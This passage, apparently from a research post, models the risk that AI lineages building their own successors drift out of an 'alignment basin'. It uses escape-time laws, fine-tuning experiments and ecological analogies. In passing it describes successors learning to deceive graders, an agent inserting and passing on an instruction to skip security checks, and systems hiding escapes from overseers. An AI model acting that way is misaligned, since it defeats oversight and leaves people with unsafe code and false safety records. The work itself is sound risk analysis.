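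The paper infers from the basin's sharp edge that one large update could push a model out while many small ones might keep it inside, but it does not test this directly. A hundred errors of 0.01 typically add up to 0.1 if they are independent, but to 1 if they all point in the same direction, which is enough to reach the edge of the basin in the running example. Small updates therefore help only if their directions vary or something corrects the model between them.

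Bach and colleagues tried gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used for each update. It lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 31.2% at best, and a tighter cap did slightly worse. This is weak evidence about the effect of step size. The training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so clipping may have barely shortened the steps.

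Choosing different training examples worked much better. Dropping the examples that produced the largest gradients and training on those near the median lowered the rate to 10.2%. The dropped examples were harmless, but many had very short answers, about 12 tokens (word fragments) on average, which clashed with the model's tendency to answer at length. A lineage could therefore pick up a substantial alignment error from data that no filter for harmful content would catch.

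In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples and measured VISAGE before and after. The score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 when they chose the examples at random, to 65.5 when they chose examples with moderate gradients, and to 48.8 when they chose those with the largest gradients. Their plots show the basin becoming much narrower with the largest-gradient examples. So the radius R, which the lifetime calculations held fixed, may change from one generation to the next. VISAGE mixes the basin's depth with its width and can't be converted into R. As an illustration, if R fell from 1 to 0.73, the same proportional drop as the score had with random examples, the lower limit on the expected lifetime at σ = 0.1 would fall from 500 million generations to about 76,000.

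These experiments also contain some evidence of a pull, but away from alignment. Bach and colleagues build on work by Ji and colleagues, who found that aligned models tend to revert towards their pre-alignment behaviour when trained further. In these experiments, models trained on large-gradient examples ended up closer to the original, unaligned model's behaviour, and further from the aligned model's, than models trained on moderate-gradient ones. In the succession map, this pull would be a constant bias b away from alignment. Ji and colleagues found that the reversion was stronger in larger models, so greater size might both widen the basin and increase the bias.

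### What a flat floor means for a lineage

Peng and colleagues measured a safety basin, the range of weights over which a model remains safe. This is not the same as a basin of attraction, because nothing in their experiment moves an altered model back toward its original weights. Their results are therefore evidence about R but do not give an estimate of the contraction factor a.

The flat floor gives some reason to worry about the value of a, because developers who correct only what a safety test detects have nothing to correct while the score stays the same. Alignment errors would then accumulate as a random walk until the lineage reached the edge, which takes a little over 100 generations on average at σ = 0.1. Making the basin 20% wider would multiply the lifetime by only about 1.4, compared with about three thousand when there is a pull with a = 0.8.

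A flat score means that refusal tests alone are unlikely to supply the pull. It does not prove that a equals 1, because a good predecessor might still correct its successor for reasons that the test doesn't measure.

A flat score would also give little warning. A system with an error of 0.95 would score as well as one with an error of zero, and the next generation could fail completely. Part of this flatness comes from scoring each answer as either safe or unsafe, because a model's tendency to refuse can weaken steadily without changing the result. Chen and colleagues found that the landscape becomes smooth when they use likelihoods, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. They argue that the basins are more than an effect of scoring, because within them a model often rewrites its answer substantially and still gets it right. That is a fair point about robustness, but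 it also shows that a model can change considerably without changing its score.

Developers could therefore look for warning signs in the probabilities, or add random noise to the weights and measure how much it takes to make the model fail. A model nearer the edge should fail with less noise. The noise test would work for an edge that random moves can reach, but it could miss a much closer one in a harmful direction.

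Two further differences limit how far these results apply to AI lineages. Distance in weights makes sense only when a successor is a fine-tuned copy of its predecessor, not when developers train it from scratch. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of alignment, since the frog-loving AI would refuse them and still resist correction.

### Three escape laws for gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. The random choice of batch adds noise, which grows with the learning rate (the size of the steps) and shrinks with the batch size. This noise can move a network from one valley of the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) to another.

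Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews three accounts of how long this takes:

- Xie and colleagues (2020) derived an exponential law like Kramers', in which escape takes exponentially longer as the barrier gets higher. The curvature of the valley also matters, so training leaves sharp valleys much sooner than flat ones.
- Mori and colleagues (2021) argued that the noise itself changes with the loss. The escape rate can then depend on a power of the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the bottom of the valley.
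- Simsekli and colleagues (2019) argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, so that a single large jump causes the escape.

During training, as in a lineage of AI generations, the escape law determines how much a small reduction in noise delays escape. Farid's table of evidence lists escape during training as proved in mathematical models, but the review states that nobody has measured which law holds when developers pretrain language models.

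Language models follow an exponential law in one setting where researchers know the noise exactly. A model that generates text at a low temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks each word) often gets stuck repeating a phrase. Farid calculated the chance of leaving each of twelve such loops in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The logarithm of that chance was nearly linear in the inverse temperature, as Kramers' law predicts. The barrier is the gap between the model's scores for the repeated word and the next-highest-scoring word. The slopes were within 5% to 12% of the predicted values. The barrier also grew with each repetition before levelling off.

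This is a neat confirmation, but the exponential form follows from the formula the program uses to pick words. There is no such formula for the noise in a training run or in the succession from one AI system to another.

A barrier that grows with time would greatly help keep a lineage aligned. Kim (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, proposes that a training method called elastic weight consolidation produces such a barrier. The method penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Kim treats the penalty as a barrier that rises with every new task, so that the escape rate falls exponentially. His simulations follow a single variable in a landscape with two valleys and do not involve a trained network. Bach and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on real models. It cut the average attack success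 rate from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason for the limited effect is that the weights that matter for earlier tasks need not be the ones that keep a model safe.

### A measured barrier fifty times too high

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured an escape barrier in training and compared it with theory. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network seems to have stopped learning. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that the network is stuck in a poor valley during the delay, until noise carries it into a better one.

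One experiment tested this on a linear network with 170 parameters, whose valleys and barriers can be calculated exactly. From a random start, the network learned both patterns in the data within about ten passes. When it started in a valley where it had learned only one pattern, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. Starting it with neither pattern learned delayed the full solution by more than 10,000 passes.

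Ersoy and Wiesner then varied the learning rate over a tenfold range and recorded how long escape took. Kramers' law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with the inverse of the noise strength, and their measurements fitted a line closely (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit). The slope gives a barrier height of 0.15 ± 0.05, whereas they had calculated a height of about 0.003 along the easiest route out.

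They attribute this fiftyfold gap to the network's movement in the other 169 dimensions, which the calculation leaves out because it follows a single path. They argue that curvature and entropy (roughly, how much room there is to wander) make the exit harder to find.

This may be right, but in the usual form of Kramers' law the curvature in other directions changes the prefactor and not the slope. Their corrections would have to vary with the noise to raise the slope. The conversion from learning rate and batch size to noise strength could also be wrong, which would change the estimated barrier by the same factor. The straight line is good evidence for an exponential law in this small network, but the height of the barrier is less certain.

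A fiftyfold error in depth would make a lifetime estimate worthless. If the calculated barrier gave an exponent of 1, the measured one would give 50, and the exponential factor in the lifetime would rise from about 3 to 5 × 10²¹. In this case the simple theory predicted far easier escape than was measured, but there is no reason to expect an error in the same direction for an alignment basin. Nobody can calculate the landscape of such a basin exactly, so a depth estimated from a few one-dimensional slices would be even less reliable.

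### The noise between generations

All three escape laws describe the noise within one training run, while a lineage's σ measures how much the finished successors of one predecessor differ from each other. These two kinds of variation can have quite different distributions. If the noise within a run is normally distributed, but one run in a thousand crosses a ridge and ends in a valley where the model deceives its graders, then the variation between generations includes rare accidents and isn't normal. Conversely, a run may contain many large jumps that have a finite variance and largely average out, so that differences between the finished models are nearly normally distributed.

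Some of the variation also comes from outside gradient descent. If developers repeat the work, the predecessor may choose different data, write different code or grade the results differently. Bach and colleagues' experiments suggest that such choices matter. With randomly selected training examples, one of three runs of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to 40.9% on school mathematics after the medical training, and the standard deviation across runs was 11.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for ordinary training on all the data. This result is weak evidence about alignment because it concerns a mathematics score and depends on a single bad run, but σ should include this kind of variation.

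Three runs are too few to measure σ. Even if the noise is normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the observed one, which is too wide for estimating a lifetime.

A proper measurement would need many successors of one parent model, with the parent choosing the data, writing the training code and grading the results afresh for each. Researchers would record the whole distribution of alignment scores, including the worst. Repeating this with parents that have different known errors would also let them estimate a.

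The number of successors determines what such an experiment could establish. With 50, the standard error of σ is about 10%. At σ = 0.1, an error of that size would make the estimated lifetime about 68 times too long or 23 times too short. With 5,000, the standard error is about 1%, which would make the lifetime uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. With about 490, the chance of seeing at least one error beyond 4σ would be 95% if the noise follows the earlier Student-t distribution and 3% if it is normal.

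The experiment is practical with fine-tuned successors. Bach and colleagues report that one pass of ordinary fine-tuning took 14.4 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B on a single H100 AI processor. At that rate, 500 successors would take 120 hours on one machine, plus time for the parent's own work and for testing. Training 500 large models from scratch would take far more computing time, and the results from fine-tuning might not apply to them.

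Choosing the score is harder. If the researchers used refusals and all the successors were on the flat floor, every model would get nearly the same result and σ would appear close to zero, even if some were about to fail. They would need a measure that changes gradually inside the basin, such as the probability of refusing, the amount of noise needed to break the model, or how well the model repairs a flawed successor. They would also have to subtract measurement error. On a test of 520 requests with a failure rate of 10%, equally aligned models could differ by about 1.3 percentage points by chance.

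Even a well-designed experiment with 500 successors would probably miss the rarest failures. If one generation in 10,000 has an accident that takes it out of the basin, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 would have one. Yet accidents at that rate would limit the expected lifetime to 10,000 generations, no matter how small the measured σ is.

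## From expected lifetime to the risk over a given number of generations

A developer about to let AI systems build the next 20 generations wants to know the chance of failure within those 20, and the expected lifetime T doesn't answer that directly. Once the hazard has settled, the chance that a lineage leaves the basin within N generations is

1 − e^(−N/T),

which is close to N/T when T is much larger than N. To keep this risk low, T has to be far longer than the plan:

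| Generations planned | T for a 10% risk | T for a 1% risk | T for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 950 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 4,700 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

In the running example at σ = 0.2, the expected lifetime is 560 generations, but 16% of lineages fail within 100 generations and 3.5% fail within 20.

### When the noise scale is uncertain

Suppose developers think that σ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. The average of the two expected lifetimes is about 265 million generations, nearly all of it from the case where σ is 0.1. But the chance of surviving 100 generations is only 92%, and the chance drops to 58% for 1,000 generations. Nearly all of this risk comes from the case where σ is 0.2.

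Averaging the hazards gives a much better estimate of the risk over 100 generations than averaging the lifetimes. The average hazard is about 1 in 1,120 per generation, which implies a 9% risk, close to the true 8%.

The average lifetime can even be infinite, for example if σ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, because T grows so fast as σ approaches zero. The risk of failure in that example is still about 1.5% over 100 generations and 10% over 1,000.

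Errors in the contraction factor and the basin radius cause the same problem, and halving the radius has the same effect as doubling the noise. If only one value changes from the running example with σ = 0.1, the risk over 100 generations reaches 1% when σ rises to about 0.156, R falls to about 0.64, or a rises to about 0.93. Smaller errors in all three can together raise the risk as much. With σ = 0.115, R = 0.83 and a = 0.85, the expected lifetime falls to roughly 10,000 generations.

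The model may also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. When the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculated risk is suspect. Their test case is risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

With normal noise at σ = 0.1, the model gives a risk of about 1 in 5 million over 100 generations. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the noise instead follows the Student-t distribution, with an expected lifetime of 2,100 generations. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.23%, about 12,000 times the figure for normal noise. Evidence about the tail of the noise could therefore change the total risk far more than further work on the normal-noise calculation.

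### How many generations are at stake

The relevant N depends on when AI systems take over building their successors and how fast they then build them. Clark's estimate of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 is close to a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who Lermen (2026) reports expects a fully automated research system made of many agents by 2028. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen.

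Others expect people to keep an important part of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that the researcher Herbie Bradley thinks models will take over the work of junior scientists but not research taste or building a long-term agenda. Anthropic thinks it likely that AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set directions and judge results. Human review could then limit how quickly generations follow each other, and the company already describes code review as a bottleneck. If AI systems did all the work, the pace would depend on available computing power.

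Over ten years, the three meanings of a generation give very different values of N. The table assumes one release every four months, as in the recent Claude series. The monthly rate for training runs and the daily rate for updates are only illustrative.

| A generation is | Pace | Generations in ten years | T for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public release | Every four months | 30 | 3,000 |
| A full training run | Monthly | 120 | 12,000 |
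| A fine-tuning update | Daily | 3,650 | 360,000 |

Each daily update may add much less error than a release does, so daily updates are not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose the lineage with σ = 0.2 has a release every four months, each made up of 120 daily updates that together give the same correction and the same stationary spread. The expected lifetime is 560 generations, or about 190 years, if we count each release as a generation, and roughly 25,000 generations, or 70 years, if we count each update. The time is shorter in the second case because the lineage can cross the edge between releases as well as at them.

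The hazard may also change over the generations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, distinguishes single updates from effects that successors inherit and from revisions to the improvement mechanism itself. A revision of the last kind could change a, σ and R together. The survey warns that such changes may invalidate earlier safety checks.

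One experiment in the survey shows an error persisting down a lineage. Researchers gave a contaminated benchmark to an agent that improves other agents, and the agent added a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites' certificates. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. For that flaw, the value of *a* seems to have been close to 1. The survey also reports that evidence of repair across successors is limited.

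Even slow growth in σ matters over many generations. If σ starts at 0.1 and grows by 2% per generation, the risk of failure is about 0.01% over the first 20 generations and roughly 8% over the first 50. The expected lifetime calculated from the initial σ would still be 530 million generations.

### Starting near the edge

A lineage that begins near the edge can fail before its hazard settles. In the linear basin at σ = 0.1, a lineage with a starting error of 0.9 has about a 0.3% chance of leaving the basin in the first few generations. If it survives those generations, it is as safe as any other lineage, so its expected lifetime is still about 528 million generations. But its risk over 100 generations is about 16,000 times that of a lineage that starts at the centre.

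The early risk is much greater if the pull fades toward the edge. In the curved basin with the same noise, a starting error of 0.9 gives roughly a 30% chance of escape before the lineage settles. Refusal tests might not reveal such an error. A 5% chance that the first system had this error would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk, which alone would exceed a 1% target.

Correcting the first system before it starts to build successors is therefore especially valuable. In the linear basin at σ = 0.1, one round of correction that reduces the error from 0.9 to 0.72 without adding noise lowers the early risk from 0.3% to about 0.003%. People can still make this correction themselves, whereas later corrections depend more on the lineage's own systems.

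### What a record without failures can show

Developers could try to estimate the hazard from experience instead of the model. If the hazard is h, the chance of n generations without a failure is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on h is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this gives the earlier limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have no deaths or complications in their series of operations. They give it for n above 30. Applied to lineages, with the exact formula for the shortest record, the limits are:

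| Generations without failure | Hazard could be as high as | T could be as low as | Risk over the next 100 could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 34 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |

Confirming a 1% risk over the next 100 generations in this way would take about 30,000 clean generations. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with computers that must almost never fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, confirming that rate directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft.

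These are upper limits on the hazard, and using them as estimates can lead to poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits may backfire when used in further calculations. For example, suppose a lineage has ten possible ways to fail and has run for 100 generations without any of them occurring. Adding up a 3% hazard for each suggests a total of 30% per generation, but the same record gives a limit of 3% for the total hazard from all ten.

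The paper recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the record with a prior (a probability distribution representing people's earlier beliefs), but warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 100 clean generations, the chance of failure in the next 100 is 50% under a prior in which every hazard from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and 29% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. It is 7% under the earlier prior, which put even odds on σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

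The 7% figure comes almost entirely from the prior. The chance of failure over 100 generations was 8% before the record began, and a hundred clean generations barely lowered it. They raise the probability that σ is 0.1 from 50% to only 54%, because even the worse lineage usually lasts that long. A thousand clean generations would raise that probability to 86%.

Even this overstates how much developers can learn from one lineage's record. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but each generation inherits error from the one before, and several may share a grader or a dataset. The first few generations of a lineage that starts at the centre are also unusually safe, so developers can't replace one long lineage with many short ones. If the improvement mechanism changes every 20 generations, no record under fixed conditions can be longer than 20 generations, so the upper limit on the hazard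 can't fall below 14%.

Developers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. If half of all escapes go unnoticed because the system hides them, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n. If systems always hide their escapes, the record will be clean whatever the hazard is.

### Extinction risk and exit times in ecology

Conservation biologists have argued for decades over how well a short population record can predict extinction. Ellner and Holmes (2008), who had been on opposite sides, worked out the theory together and resolved part of the dispute in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*. Their model treats the logarithm of population size as a random walk with a trend, which corresponds to a lineage with no pull and a constant bias.

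Suppose n observed changes are the only evidence about the trend, and the forecast covers N future steps. If the noise is small compared with the distance to the threshold, one can convert the estimated risk to a position on the standard normal curve and attach a margin of

1.96 × √(N/n)

on either side. Even if the noise scale is known exactly, 20 observed generations and an estimated risk of 1% over the next 100 give an interval from practically zero to 98%. For a forecast of only four generations, the interval for the same estimate is 0.07% to 7.4%.

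However, Holmes and colleagues had found fairly narrow intervals for many threatened vertebrates with only 20 years of data. Ellner and Holmes explain that these populations fluctuated little from year to year, so most of their estimated risks were close to 0 or 1, where intervals are narrow. The same can happen in a lineage. If developers could establish that σ was between 0.1 and 0.13, and knew the other values, T could still range from about 280,000 to 530 million generations, but the risk over 100 generations would be below 0.04% throughout that range. Developers can therefore know the risk over a fixed period well enough to act on it even when the expected lifetime is very uncertain. Ellner and Holmes add that such forecasts omit rare catastrophes and unexpected changes in conditions, which are also the main omissions from a lineage's normal-noise estimate.

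Short records are more useful for comparing options. McCarthy and colleagues (2003) compared true and predicted extinction risks over 100 years for 160 combinations of parameters. The rank correlation was 0.59 with 10 years of data and 0.89 with 100 years. Predictions from 10 years of data identified the best management decision 67% to 74% of the time. By analogy, developers might be able to tell which of two training procedures gives the longer-lived lineage before they can say how long either lineage would last.

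Ecologists have also proposed expected lifetime as a measure of resilience. The classical measure, which corresponds to R, is the largest single disturbance from which a system can recover. In *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience*, Arani, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) object that real systems rarely recover from one disturbance before the next arrives, so several small ones can together push a system out of its basin. They prefer the mean exit time because it accounts for the noise as well as the shape of the basin and is easy to interpret as a life expectancy.

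Their method starts from a long series of measurements. They divide the observed states into bins and calculate, for each bin, the average rate of change D₁ (the pull) and half the variance of the change per unit of time, D₂ (the noise). The expected exit time from a state x then satisfies

D₁(x)·T′(x) + D₂(x)·T″(x) = −1,

with T = 0 at the edge between the two basins. Here T′ and T″ are the slope and curvature of the exit time as the starting state varies. The solution gives a separate expected lifetime for every starting point. To get one figure for the whole basin, they average these lifetimes according to how often the system occupies each state. They also suggest reporting the median.

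The method needs a great deal of data. Arani and colleagues first tested it on a simulated plant population under grazing, with 60,000 data points over 12,000 simulated days. The true mean exit times were 251 days from the overgrazed state and 65 days from the healthy one, so the series covered about 38 visits to each. Even so, the 95% interval for the longer exit time ran from 235 to 463 days.

They then applied it to algae levels in a Wisconsin lake, recorded every minute through most of a year, and to a Greenland ice-core record of the last glacial period. In the ice-core record, the cold state lasted about 550 years on average and the warmer state about 380. Both series contained many transitions between states. According to the paper, a meaningful estimate requires observing several.

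The method also assumes that conditions stay constant, that the future depends only on the present state, and that the noise is normal and uncorrelated. Arani and colleagues checked that these assumptions held approximately in their data. But the analysis of Greenland ice-core data that Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's work draws on found heavy-tailed jumps, so researchers can disagree about the noise even when a record contains many escapes. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of variables, which would be a serious problem for an alignment error with many components.

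Developers have much less usable data on an AI lineage. They have no agreed measure of x, they keep changing the system, and they can't let a powerful lineage leave the basin several times to collect data. Arani and colleagues suggest combining shorter records from many similar systems, as in laboratory experiments on water fleas. For AI, developers could run many lineages of small fine-tuned models in a contained setting until a fair number failed. That could test whether the escape formulas predict lifetimes at all, though the measured lifetimes might not apply to larger models.
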